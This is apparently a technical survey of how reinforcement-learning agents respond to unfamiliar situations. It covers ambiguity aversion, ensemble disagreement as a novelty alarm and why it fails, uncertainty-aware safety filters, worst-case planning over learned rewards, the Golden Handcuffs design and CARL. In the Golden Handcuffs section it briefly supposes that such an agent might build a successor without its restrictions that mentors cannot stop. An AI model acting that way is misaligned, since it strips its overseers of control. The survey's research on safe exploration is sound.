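Grau-Moya and colleagues use a game to explain the problem. A player sees two transparent boxes with ten coloured marbles in each, chooses a box, and gets the value of one marble drawn from it at random. Green marbles are worth +1, red ones −1 and white ones 0. Nobody tells the player what blue marbles are worth.

A box of green and red marbles involves risk, because the outcome is uncertain but the player can work out the probabilities. A box of blue marbles involves ambiguity, because the player can't. Five kinds of agent choose as follows:

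| Agent | Left averages −0.4, right +0.4 | Left pays 0 for certain, right is half green, half red | Left has a known average of 0, right is all blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises average payoff, no prior for blue | right | indifferent | undefined |
| Risk-averse, no prior for blue | right | left | undefined |
| Bayes-optimal, with a prior for blue | right | indifferent | indifferent |
| Risk-averse, with a prior for blue | right | left | left |
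| Ambiguity-averse | right | indifferent | left |

The prior here makes payoffs of −1, 0 and +1 equally likely for each blue marble. Their average is 0, so the Bayes-optimal agent has no preference between the blue box and the known one. It treats a missing payoff as a lottery with known odds. Ordinary meta-training produces agents of this kind. Like the average-reward planner that faced lava, they avoid an unfamiliar option only if its average payoff under the prior is bad, not merely because it is unfamiliar.

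The risk-averse agent with a prior avoids the blue box, but it also turns down a fair gamble with known odds. The ambiguity-averse agent accepts such gambles and avoids only the one whose odds are unknown.

A pessimistic prior can't fully reproduce this behaviour, as the economist Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961. Suppose a player avoids a box with an unknown mixture of red and green marbles because they expect six of the ten to be red, which gives an average payoff of −0.2. If red and green swap payoffs, the same belief gives +0.2, and the player should want the box. In Ellsberg's thought experiments, people avoid it both times. A player with two priors, with six red marbles expected under one and four under the other, would do the same if they valued the box by the lower of the two averages. That value is −0.2 both before and after the swap.

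Economists disagree about whether such caution is rational. Some think it is a flaw to be unwilling to settle on one prior, while others think it is unreasonable to act confidently on a prior that somebody made up. Grau-Moya and colleagues note both views and ask how an agent could learn either attitude from experience.

### Learning to dislike risk

To make an agent risk-averse, they rig its training environment. The agent estimates the value V of each possible outcome, and the environment changes the odds in response:

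new probability of an outcome ∝ original probability × exp(βV)

When β is negative, outcomes that the agent rates poorly become more frequent. With β = −1, the box that is half green and half red comes up green with probability e^−1 / (e^−1 + e) = 0.12. It therefore pays −0.76 on average, which is worse than a certain 0. For small β, the agent learns to value a choice at roughly its average payoff plus β times the variance.

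In tests with the original odds, agents trained with β = −1 mostly chose an urn with a guaranteed payoff of 0 over one with mixed marbles. Agents trained with higher β gambled more, and those trained with β = 0 were close to neutral.

This method trains an agent to avoid variation among payoffs it can estimate, but does not train it for cases where it has no basis for an estimate.

### An ensemble with a policy on top

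Training networks to respond to ambiguity takes two stages. In the urn experiments, Grau-Moya and colleagues first trained an ensemble of 20 recurrent networks on urns with red, white and green marbles. Each network estimates how much reward each action will bring. Because the networks all train on the same tasks, their estimates for these colours approach the same Bayes-optimal values. Training does not constrain their estimates for other colours, which can differ because each network started from different random weights.

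The researchers then froze the ensemble and trained another network, the top-level policy, to choose the actions. This network receives the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's estimates for each action, along with its own last action and reward, but no information about the marbles themselves. Its training urns contain the familiar colours and also blue marbles, which were absent from the ensemble's training. The top-level policy can therefore learn what tends to happen when the ensemble's estimates differ from one another.

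The test replaced blue marbles with yellow ones, a colour absent from both stages. The agent chose between an urn of white marbles and an urn with one of the 66 possible mixtures of ten red, green and yellow marbles. The more yellow marbles the urn held, the more the ensemble's estimates differed. The mean estimate still rose with the number of green marbles and fell with the number of red ones.

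If blue marbles gave a reward of −1 in training, the agent chose the white urn more often as the number of yellow marbles grew. If they gave +1 or +2, it chose the urn with yellow marbles more often.

In a harder version, the agent couldn't see the urns' contents and had 20 draws to discover them. It always started with the white urn, which is sensible because a single draw reveals the reward from an urn of one colour. After that, agents with bad experience of blue marbles mostly avoided the urn with yellow ones, and agents with good experience sought it out.

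The researchers also tried the method in a grid world. The agent walked around a room with 20 marbles for 80 steps and could see two tiles in every direction. The ensemble had trained on green and red marbles, the top-level policy had also trained on blue ones, and grey ones were added for the test. Over 200 random rooms, an agent for which blue had been good picked up more grey marbles than one for which blue had been bad, and the first agent still avoided red ones. The second, more cautious agent collected slightly fewer green marbles because it had to walk around both red and grey ones.

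### How new the new marbles were

These results show that an agent's learned response to one unfamiliar colour can transfer to another. It is less clear whether the response would transfer to lava, because of how the input encodes colours. Each colour has its own slot, which is 1 if a marble has that colour and 0 otherwise. The slots for blue and yellow were always 0 while the ensemble trained. Gradient descent doesn't adjust a weight whose input is always 0, so the weights for those slots would have kept their random starting values unless some other part of training changed them.

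Yellow marbles were therefore almost bound to make the networks disagree, in much the same way as blue marbles did. The top-level policy sees only the ensemble's estimates, so yellow marbles were hardly new to it. A camera image of lava would be a harder test, because its pixels would pass through weights that training has adjusted in every network, and the networks might all respond to it in the same way.

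### How the top-level policy can go wrong

The same method produced cautious and bold agents, depending only on the rewards for blue marbles. We should expect this because the top-level policy is an ordinary meta-trained agent, which learns the average consequence of acting when the ensemble disagrees. If 60% of unfamiliar marbles give a reward of +1 in training and the rest give −1, the average is +0.2, and the best policy is to pick them up. The agent still has an implicit prior, but it is now a prior over the rewards that unfamiliar things tend to give.

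The designers have to choose unfamiliar examples whose payoffs resemble those of the surprises the agent will meet. If they add bonus objects to make training more varied, they may teach the agent to approach whatever it doesn't recognise, including lava.

If the top-level policy can see the situation directly, it could learn to be cautious near people and bold in an empty room. But it could also learn that blue marbles are bad and ignore the ensemble. That rule would earn just as much reward in training but would be useless on yellow marbles. Grau-Moya and colleagues warn of this problem and leave it to future work.

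A policy given all 20 of the ensemble's estimates might recognise blue marbles from the particular pattern of those estimates, so in the urn experiments the researchers gave it only their mean and standard deviation. In the grid world, they gave the top-level policy the raw estimates. That policy used an unusual mean, as well as disagreement, as a sign of novelty, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement.

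### Drift towards the best constant answer

The method relies on networks disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks tended to give the same answer to all of them, which could undermine the method. This answer was often close to the one that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to use it for every input. For a network that predicts a number and is scored on squared error, that is the average of the training labels.

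They tested eight datasets of images and text, including photographs of objects, skin lesions, faces and product reviews. The shifted inputs included blurred or noisy images, sketches of objects that the network had been trained to recognise in photographs, and reviews by other users. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the networks' outputs generally came to the best constant. The trend appeared with three loss functions and in both convolutional networks and transformers.

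Some of the networks predicted a mean and a standard deviation for the label. Their predicted standard deviation grew on unfamiliar inputs, so the drift isn't simply outputs shrinking to zero.

Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the later layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed set of numbers, the biases. Training shapes the weights to respond strongly to a few directions in which the training data vary. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so its signal weakens from layer to layer and the biases determine most of the output. The researchers calculated what a network would output if no signal reached one of its last layers, and the result closely matched the best constant. They also proved that the signal can weaken in this way in a simplified type of deep network.

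Images altered to fool a digit classifier were an exception, because they produced stronger signals than normal images and moved the output away from the constant. Another exception was a network that estimated people's ages. Its estimates drifted as expected on blurred faces but rose when the researchers added speckled noise, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

A network's architecture also affects its outputs far from the training data. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that infinitely wide networks without it can, for some training sets, produce outputs that grow without limit away from the data, and that including it once, anywhere in the network, keeps the expected output bounded. In small tests with one input, ordinary networks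 continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while the outputs of normalised networks levelled off.

An ensemble would work well as an alarm in the straight-line case, because small differences in slope produce large disagreements far from the starting point. Two lines that start together with slopes of 1.0 and 1.1 are 0.1 apart at a distance of 1 and 10 apart at a distance of 100. Kang and colleagues studied inputs with many dimensions, such as images, where drift toward a constant answer appears to be more common. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts both findings in their own settings but considers the constant answer more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling value than an absurd one.

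### Using the drift for caution

Kang and colleagues also put the drift to use. In their example, a network has to sort images into ten classes and earns +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained it to predict the reward of each option, and it then took the option with the highest prediction. A class is right for one image in ten, so its average reward is

(1 × 1 + 9 × (−4)) / 10 = −3.5

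Abstaining always earns 0. A network that drifts to these averages will therefore abstain.

On four datasets, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Standard classifiers never abstained, because abstaining was never the right label in their training data. The two did about equally well on familiar images, but the reward-predicting networks gained a growing lead in reward as the images shifted further from the training data. They also came fairly close to the reward of a classifier that the researchers had tuned on the shifted images.

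This caution depends on the training data as well as the rewards. The average reward of −3.5 comes from records that include many wrong choices. If the records came from an expert who always picked the right class, every class would average +1, and a drifting network would guess.

### The average reward of an unseen terrain

A robot that learns its reward with a network could meet the same problem in Lavaland. The training map there was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with intended rewards of +0.1 and −0.2. Suppose that a network learns to predict the reward of a cell from its image, with squared error as the loss. Leaving aside the target, the best constant is

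0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = +0.01

If an image of lava is strange enough to make the network's output drift all the way to the best constant, lava gets a reward of +0.01. The robot would then choose to cross lava rather than grass. With absolute error as the loss, the best constant would be the median, +0.1, and lava would get the same reward as dirt.

Better behaviour in the training data makes this worse. If the network learned from the cells that a careful robot visited, 95% of them dirt, the constant would rise to +0.085. The same applies to networks that estimate future reward. A successful agent collects mostly high values, so an unfamiliar state would look like a typical good one.

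The constant makes the robot avoid unfamiliar cells only if bad outcomes are common enough in training. If a tenth of the cells were pits with a reward of −10, the constant would fall to −0.99, and the robot would avoid lava without ever having encountered it. Drift therefore gives the designer some control over what the robot does in unfamiliar places, but only through the average training reward, which few designers choose with unfamiliar hazards in mind.

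Language models allow more precise control. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to answer questions and found that it defaulted to the answers given for the unfamiliar training examples, those that required knowledge it lacked. When they labelled these examples "I don't know", the model gave this answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they spread the same number of "I don't know" labels at random over all the examples, its answers didn't vary with familiarity.

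They also trained models to predict a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for false ones. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the model's predictions for unfamiliar test questions moved towards 1, and when all were false, they moved towards 0. This closely resembles the result with blue marbles, where the rewards for unfamiliar training examples also determined the value the system assigned to new ones, although the researchers used no ensemble here. All the test questions had the same form as the training questions, however, so the experiment doesn't cover a new kind of reward.

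### When every network drifts to the same answer

The networks in an ensemble train on the same data with the same loss, so they have the same best constant prediction. If two of them each come within 0.05 of it, they can't be more than 0.1 apart. Their disagreement must therefore disappear if they all drift far enough toward that constant.

This doesn't contradict the result with yellow marbles, because disagreement may rise at first and fall later. As a rough model, suppose that each network's output is the shared constant plus a signal from the input, and that only a fraction of the signal reaches the output:

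| Input | Spread of the networks' signals | Fraction that reaches the output | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Somewhat unfamiliar | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Very unfamiliar | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With these invented numbers, a threshold of 0.3 would flag the somewhat unfamiliar input but miss the very unfamiliar one, on which the networks agree even more than on familiar inputs. The top-level policy of Grau-Moya and colleagues would then act as it does in familiar situations. The mean of the estimates wouldn't reveal the problem either, because an average value is usually within the normal range.

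Neither group tested this directly. The evidence for drift in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* comes from measuring how far networks' outputs were from the constant, and the marble experiments used small, simple inputs. But the concern also applies beyond drift. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that measuring disagreement between networks doesn't compare an input with the training inputs. It reveals unfamiliar inputs only if the networks happen to respond to them differently, and this has to be checked by experiment.

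The predictions of larger networks may also differ less from one another. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) proposes that a wide network behaves somewhat like an average of many smaller ones. Averages vary less than single values. If the predictions of independent networks have a standard deviation of 1, averages of 100 of them have a standard deviation of 0.1. The paper built ensembles out of smaller ensembles. As the smaller ensembles grew, their predictions differed less, and the overall ensemble became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Wide networks showed similar patterns.

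### Tests on robots and simulated bodies

Recent experiments have tested disagreement in world models, which are networks that predict what will happen next so that an agent can plan or practise using the predictions. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, examined a widely used type that works from camera images. They trained it on four simulated bodies, each time with an ensemble of five networks that predicted the model's next internal state, and then had the model predict 50 steps ahead.

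When the imagined run started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the predicted positions of the body moved further from the true ones. The model had drifted back to familiar states, where the networks agreed, even though the real body would not have been there. It also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. A model that used positions and speeds instead of images became unstable in such cases, but its disagreement stayed high, so disagreement could still be used to detect the problem.

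Here the imagined states drift, not the answer to a fixed input, so the mechanism differs from the one Kang and colleagues describe. The effect is similar, and it comes with the overestimates of reward that the terrain example would lead us to expect. Berger and colleagues call their evidence for the attraction towards familiar states qualitative, but they measured the fall in disagreement and the growth in error directly.

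Disagreement between networks can also fail to warn of errors when nothing looks unfamiliar. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) used three networks to predict the next camera image, in compressed form, as a simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block. When the floor was made slippery, so that the block slid on after a push, the error in its predicted position rose to 2.79 times the usual level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 5% of normal runs but only 2% of slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any of the physical changes did.

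The networks received the last three frames, which were enough to infer how the block was moving. Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all motion, and the prediction error hardly changed. The networks had not been using the motion, probably because the training floor was always the same and the block moved only while the robot pushed it. They argue that a more varied ensemble wouldn't help, because networks that don't use the relevant evidence can't make different predictions from it.

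Under normal conditions, on the training floor, disagreement ranked the situations by error fairly well one step ahead (a rank correlation of 0.56), but this fell to 0.22 by 15 imagined steps. The study covers one task, and its three networks trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model, though that model also ignored the motion.

A change in reward, like a slippery floor, can be invisible. If a familiar tile starts to carry a penalty but looks the same, every network in the ensemble will still give it the old value with high confidence. The agent could notice the change only from the rewards it receives. Khan and Šiljak found that the gap between prediction and observation rose to 2.08 times its usual level when the floor was slippery. Because this signal arrives only after the agent has moved, it may come too late if the hazard is lava, although it is soon enough for a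 slippery floor.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) found similar results in a wider comparison. It tested eight detectors, including ensemble disagreement, on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Several detectors reliably caught corrupted observations, but changes in what the agent's actions did remained difficult to detect.

### Treating disagreement as a hazard

The best evidence for using ensemble disagreement comes from a robot whose designers wrote its response to disagreement by hand. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter that checks a robot's planned actions and overrides those that could lead to a failure. The filter counts a predicted step as a failure if the world model detects a known hazard or if an ensemble's predictions for that step disagree too much. It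 then computes which situations would make such a failure unavoidable and steers the robot away from them.

Because people wrote this rule, the filter's caution doesn't depend on the rewards unfamiliar things gave in training. The researchers also needed no unfamiliar examples to set the limit on disagreement. They set it so that most familiar runs from a separate set of recordings stay below it.

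In one test, a simulated car had to stay out of a region that never appeared in its 1,000 training runs. The filter detected 95% of the unsafe situations and let through 93% of the safe ones. But when the researchers set the limit 0.3 too high, the filter detected only 43% of the unsafe situations.

Seo and colleagues also tried judging each predicted state by how familiar it looked, ignoring the step that led to it. That version detected only 56% of the unsafe situations. When a simulated car drove into an unfamiliar region, the world model tended to predict that it was back in a safe, familiar place, much like the drift that Berger and colleagues observed. Measuring disagreement at the step itself can detect when the prediction becomes unreliable.

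In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known hazards only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known hazards and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| The same, with a cruder measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The cruder measure also counts ordinary randomness as disagreement, so the robot often stopped before finishing. With the better measure, the filter allowed a third fewer failures than a filter for known hazards, but it left more attempts unfinished. The researchers also tested both filters on a real robot arm playing the block game Jenga, replaying 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. The filter with the better measure prevented more collapses.

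These hazards were new combinations of familiar objects and movements, which the ensemble did flag as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions occur. Their statistical guarantee limits how often the filter raises a false alarm on familiar data, but not how many hazards it misses. If no known hazard is in view and the networks' predictions all agree, the filter lets the robot go ahead, even if those predictions are all wrong.

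## Worst-case planning over uncertain rewards

An agent can predict rewards with an ensemble of networks, then choose actions that do well even under the networks with the lowest predictions. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues built such an agent in *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021). Like the pessimistic planner in inverse reward design, it considers many possible reward functions and plans for the bad ones, but its reward functions come from trained networks rather than an explicit prior.

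The simplest task uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The agent sees an image and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten of them stand for the digits and give a reward of 1 if they match the image and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which the researchers describe as asking for help, always gives 0.25. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters. Asking for help is now the sensible choice, because it gave 0.25 every time in training, while each digit was wrong for about nine training images in ten. The agent knows the actions only by number, so their labels don't indicate that the eleventh is safe.

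An agent that trains one network to predict rewards and takes the action with the highest prediction asks for help with fewer than 2% of the clothing images. It fails to ask whenever any of the ten digit predictions exceeds 0.25. If the network's outputs had drifted to the best constants, as in the experiments by Kang and colleagues, each digit would have a predicted reward of about 0.1 and the agent would always ask for help, so the networks here evidently did not drift that far.

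### From an ensemble to a policy

Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks on the same digits, each with different random starting weights and a different order of images. They treat each network as a sample from a posterior over reward functions. The prior is implicit and depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure.

The planner is an algorithm called k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation. It starts with a policy, which gives each action a probability in each situation, and repeats four steps:

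1. Draw N networks from the ensemble.
2. Calculate how much reward the current policy would earn under each network.
3. Keep the k networks under which it would earn least, and average their reward functions.
4. Make actions more likely if they would have earned more than the policy did under these averages so far.

With N = 20 and 100 rounds, each of the 2,000 networks is used once. The planner maximises average reward if k equals N, and comes close to planning for the worst case if k is 1 and N is large.

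Suppose the image shows a boot, and 60% of the networks predict a reward of 0.9 for the digit 3 and 0 for the other digits. The rest predict 0.9 for one of four other digits and 0 for all the others, with 10% of the networks for each of the four. All the networks predict 0.25 for help.

| Policy | Average over the ensemble | Expected reward under the worst of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose 3 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
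| Choose among the five digits with equal probability | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ask for help | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average-reward planner chooses 3. A sample of 20 networks almost always includes one that gives 3 a reward of 0, so the pessimistic planner asks for help. Spreading its choices over the five digits would protect it against any single network, but would earn less reward than asking for help.

This works only if the networks agree about help but disagree about the digits. Mohammedalamen and colleagues attribute the agreement to the tendency of many training procedures to keep weights small. A network can predict a constant reward using only a constant in its last layer, so the weights connecting that output to the image shrink towards zero. The digit experiments used no explicit penalty on large weights, so any such tendency must have come from other parts of the training procedure.

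### Results with clothing and letters

The researchers tested two versions of the planner. One looked for a single policy for the whole set of new images, judging each network by the policy's average reward over those images. The other planned for each image separately. The table shows how often the agents asked for help. The figures for one network were calculated from the ratios the paper reports.

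| New images | One network | Worst of 20, all images together | Worst of 20, each image separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | about 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | about 1% | 6% | 68% |

The two versions differ so much because a network that predicts low rewards for a boot may predict high ones for a shirt. These differences largely cancel out over thousands of images, so the lowest average prediction among the 20 networks is not much lower than the others. When the planner considers one image at a time, it can use whichever network predicts the lowest reward for that image. The pessimistic planner in Lavaland similarly worked better when it took the worst case for each cell separately.

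When the most cautious agent did not ask for help with a letter, it was usually a letter such as o, s or z, which looks like a digit. On ordinary test digits, every agent chose the right action 96% to 99% of the time.

### Cautious actions that are harder to find

A fixed rule such as "ask for help when unsure" would also solve this first task. The second task has no help action. Action a, numbered from 0 to 9, earns a + 1 if it matches the digit and −(a + 2)/9 if it doesn't. Action 0 can therefore win 1 or lose 0.22, and action 9 can win 10 or lose 1.22. An agent that chose the same action for every digit would earn on average

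(1/10) × (a + 1) − (9/10) × (a + 2)/9 = −0.1

whichever action it chose. The actions differ only in how much is at stake, so the lower numbers are more cautious. On clothing, the agents that planned for the worst of 10 or 20 networks chose lower numbers on average than the less pessimistic ones. The order was the same on letters, but the differences were smaller when the agents planned for all the letters together.

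The third task adds a help action that earns 0.05 if a signal in the input shows that help is available, and −1.22 otherwise. On clothing, the pessimistic agents asked for help much more often than the others when it was available. When it was unavailable, they never asked and chose low-numbered digits instead. This is better evidence of learned caution than the first task provides, because no single action is always safe.

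Caution reduced performance on familiar digits. When it could ask for help and planned for each image separately, the most cautious agent chose the right digit for 84% of the test images and asked for help with 10%. An agent that planned for the average of its networks chose the right digit 99% of the time.

### An obstacle in a new place

In the last task, the agent drives along a two-lane road with a ditch on either side. It can see two spaces ahead and drive up to three spaces per step. It earns 1 for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each ditch space, and loses twice its speed when it drives over an obstacle. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but could also appear on the road in the test.

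Agents that planned for the average reward drove at full speed almost all the time. The more pessimistic agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. According to Mohammedalamen and colleagues, this happened because some networks extended the penalty from the ditch to the road and others didn't.

The planner's caution therefore depends on how many networks extend the penalty. At full speed, driving three spaces earns 3 points and hitting an obstacle loses 6. If a tenth of the networks apply this penalty on the road, driving over the obstacle still earns 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 points on average. A draw of 20 networks includes at least one that applies the penalty 88% of the time, so the pessimistic planner usually takes it into account. If only one network in a hundred extended the penalty, the chance would be 18%. If none did, the planner would ignore the obstacle for every choice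 of k and N.

The input format probably helped. It marks obstacles in a separate layer, and the networks scan the input with small filters, so a filter that responds to an obstacle in the ditch can also respond to one on the road. The obstacle was a familiar object in an unfamiliar place. Lava would be a harder test because the input has no layer for it.

### What the planner needs to know

The method can find a cautious action only if training has made the networks confident about one. The researchers repeated the first task with noisy rewards and different amounts of data. With 1% of the digits, pessimism no longer made the agents more cautious, because the networks had not learned that help gives a small but steady reward. With 10%, pessimism made the agents more cautious than it did with the full dataset. Adding familiar data therefore doesn't always lead to more caution, although the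 runs also differed in batch size and number of passes through the data.

The networks' confidence can also be misplaced. If help were unavailable in the new situation and training had never included such a case, all the networks would still predict 0.25. The third task avoids this problem because its training data include such cases. The researchers defined no true reward for the new situations, so they could judge only whether the agents' behaviour looked cautious.

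The spread of the predictions matters just as much. Nobody designs it, and the previous section described several ways the networks in an ensemble can make the same mistake. If they all predict the same harmless reward for lava, worst-case planning will also treat lava as harmless.

Finally, the planner needs an exact model of everything except the reward. In the driving task, it had the probability that obstacles would appear on the road before the agent ever drove there. It also kept a table of all the states and calculated the value of each policy exactly. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call known dynamics a strong assumption. Without it, a sound method would apparently need policies that depend on the agent's whole history, which are too complex for typical environments.

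They do prove that the planner converges in tasks without a fixed end. After T rounds, with probability 1 − p, the best policy found so far falls short of the optimum for the k-of-N objective by at most

2U√(|A|/T) / (1 − γ) + 4U√(2 log(1/p) / T)

Here U is the largest possible size of a reward, |A| is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. The driving task had five actions, γ = 0.99 and 100 rounds, so the first term alone is about 45U. Returns are scaled to the size of a single reward, so two policies' returns can differ by at most 2U, and the bound rules out no policy. In practice, the policies' value levelled off quickly. Even with unlimited rounds, the theorem guarantees only the best policy for the ensemble's reward functions, whether or not these resemble the true one.

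### Golden Handcuffs

The Golden Handcuffs agent, a theoretical design from 2026, has a prior that includes a very bad outcome by definition, so it doesn't depend on networks that happen to disagree. The real environment gives rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards from −L to 1, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. Under this prior, an agent that has been earning high rewards could lose a lot by trying something new.

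The prior includes every environment that a computer program could simulate. An environment with a description of n bits gets a weight of 2^−n, so simpler environments are more probable. The agent updates this prior by Bayes' rule and maximises expected reward. It has no separate rule for pessimism, because the outcome −L lowers the expected reward.

Suppose that nobody has ever opened a certain valve. The prior includes a program that describes the real world, and another that describes a world that is identical until someone opens the valve, after which every reward is −L. Both programs predict the same past, so no amount of experience with the valve closed can rule out the second. If the second kind of world has posterior probability p, the value of opening the valve is at most

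(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

With p = 0.001, this is 0.998 if L is 1, but −1 if L is 1,999.

The design includes mentors, which are policies the designers trust. A mentor takes over whenever the highest value the agent can expect is −1 or less. Mentors also take over at random, so the agent can learn from their behaviour instead of exploring alone. At step t, a mentor's turn starts with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.

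The first theorem concerns performance. It compares the value of the agent's policy with that of the best mentor at each step and adds up the squared shortfalls. This sum grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3) log T over T steps, so the average squared shortfall tends to zero. Random takeovers also become rarer, but only slowly. With γ = 0.99, the bound on their share of all steps is still about 7% after a trillion steps. Takeovers for safety have a limit that doesn't depend on how long the agent runs:

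expected number of steps with a safety takeover ≤ L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

Here w is the prior probability of the real environment. If w is 2^−100, L is 1,999 and γ is 0.99, the limit is about 14 million steps.

The second theorem concerns safety. Let E be an event that a program can recognise, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. If E happens for some other reason, such as an accident, a mentor takes over immediately. One more bit in the description of E doubles the required L. A larger L gives protection beyond the first occurrence. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, E must have happened at least 36 times before the agent will cause it.

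### What the theorems assume

The performance theorem requires that the prior include the real environment and that real rewards never fall below 0. The safety theorem needs neither condition, because its proof relies only on how many possible worlds the prior includes. But it prevents a harm only if the mentors never cause that harm first, even when they take over partway through a situation they did not create, and only if the harm has a short enough description. A program that recognises an open valve might be short, but one that recognises every way of injuring a person could be very long.

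The agent treats good and bad events that have never happened the same way, so it would avoid the pot of gold as reliably as the lava. If no mentor can achieve some outstanding result, and the result is simple to describe, the agent won't achieve it either. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor that took over later might be unable to stop that successor.

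### Why a trained network does not inherit the guarantee

No computer can run this agent, because nobody can compute a posterior over all programs. Its designers suggest that deep networks may approximate this inference, so existing training methods might be adaptable, but they report no experiments.

The exact agent expects −L in some worlds because its prior includes those worlds and past experience can't exclude them. If all the rewards in a network's training tasks lie between 0 and 1, widening its output range would not by itself teach it to predict −L. Designers would have to add tasks in which unfamiliar events lead to −L. The network would then learn caution from those examples, like the agents that learned from blue marbles, and it would be just as uncertain which new events the network would treat as similar to them.

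Small errors would also matter far more than usual. If the correct probability of disaster is 0.001 and a network outputs 0.0001, its average log loss increases by only 0.0014. With L = 1,999 and a reward of 1 if all goes well, however, the error raises the value from −1 to 0.8, and no mentor takes over. A large L makes the theorem strong, but it also magnifies errors about rare events, which ordinary training corrects least.

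### CARL and unknown dynamics

In the driving task of Mohammedalamen and colleagues, the agent knew how the world would respond but not what the rewards would be. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite problem, with known rewards and unknown dynamics, in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*. Their method, CARL, trains an agent in simulated environments with varied dynamics, then adapts it to a new environment where failures are dangerous.

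In one test, a car had to turn right at a corner without touching the edge of the road. During practice, its width varied between 0.05 and 0.1, and nobody told the agent the width. An ensemble of five networks learned to predict the next state and whether it would be a catastrophe, using labels the designers supplied. The agent then had to drive cars up to 0.2 wide.

At each step, CARL simulates many sequences of actions and takes the first action of the best one. One version scores each sequence by averaging only the worse half of its predicted outcomes. The other subtracts a penalty whenever a network predicts a catastrophe with a probability above 50%. The penalty is at least 10,000 points for each network and step, so one network's prediction can outweigh the ordinary reward. Both versions keep training on new experience, which narrows their predictions and makes them less cautious over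 time.

Zhang and colleagues compared CARL with the same kind of planner without pessimism, a version of MAML, and an agent that had practised against an adversary. With the widest car, only the version of CARL with labelled catastrophes completed the turn. In another test, the agents controlled a half-cheetah with a disabled front foot after practising with other joints disabled. CARL with labels earned about 1,400 points, compared with nearly 1,200 for the planner without pessimism and 750 for the version of CARL that considered only low rewards. When a robot hand had to rotate balls of new sizes, CARL dropped fewer than the planner without pessimism if it had labels, but more if it didn't.

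Nearly every method failed on every attempt when the agent had to balance a pole at least 1.5 long after practising with poles shorter than 0.8, and CARL only delayed the failure. More caution could be harmful. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold for a predicted catastrophe from 50% to 25%, the car often did not turn and sometimes hit other edges that it had not encountered in practice.

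### Where the very bad outcome enters

The three methods differ in what determines the size of a feared loss and what makes the agent expect it:

| Method | Size of the loss | Why the agent expects it in a new situation |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Be Cautious* | Training examples | Some networks happen to extend a low reward to it |
| Golden Handcuffs | The designer's choice of L | The prior includes worlds in which any simple new event leads to −L |
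| CARL with labelled catastrophes | A penalty that the designer sets | Networks find it similar to labelled catastrophes |

The first column matters even when the networks disagree about lava. In the driving task, the largest penalty for an obstacle was 6. If the most pessimistic network gave lava the same penalty, worst-case planning would still favor a shortcut through lava that saved 10 points, even if the lava would destroy the car. CARL's penalty is large enough to prevent this, but it applies only if at least one network predicts a catastrophe. If the designers had labelled only the edges of the road as catastrophic, the networks would have had no examples to teach them that lava is catastrophic too.
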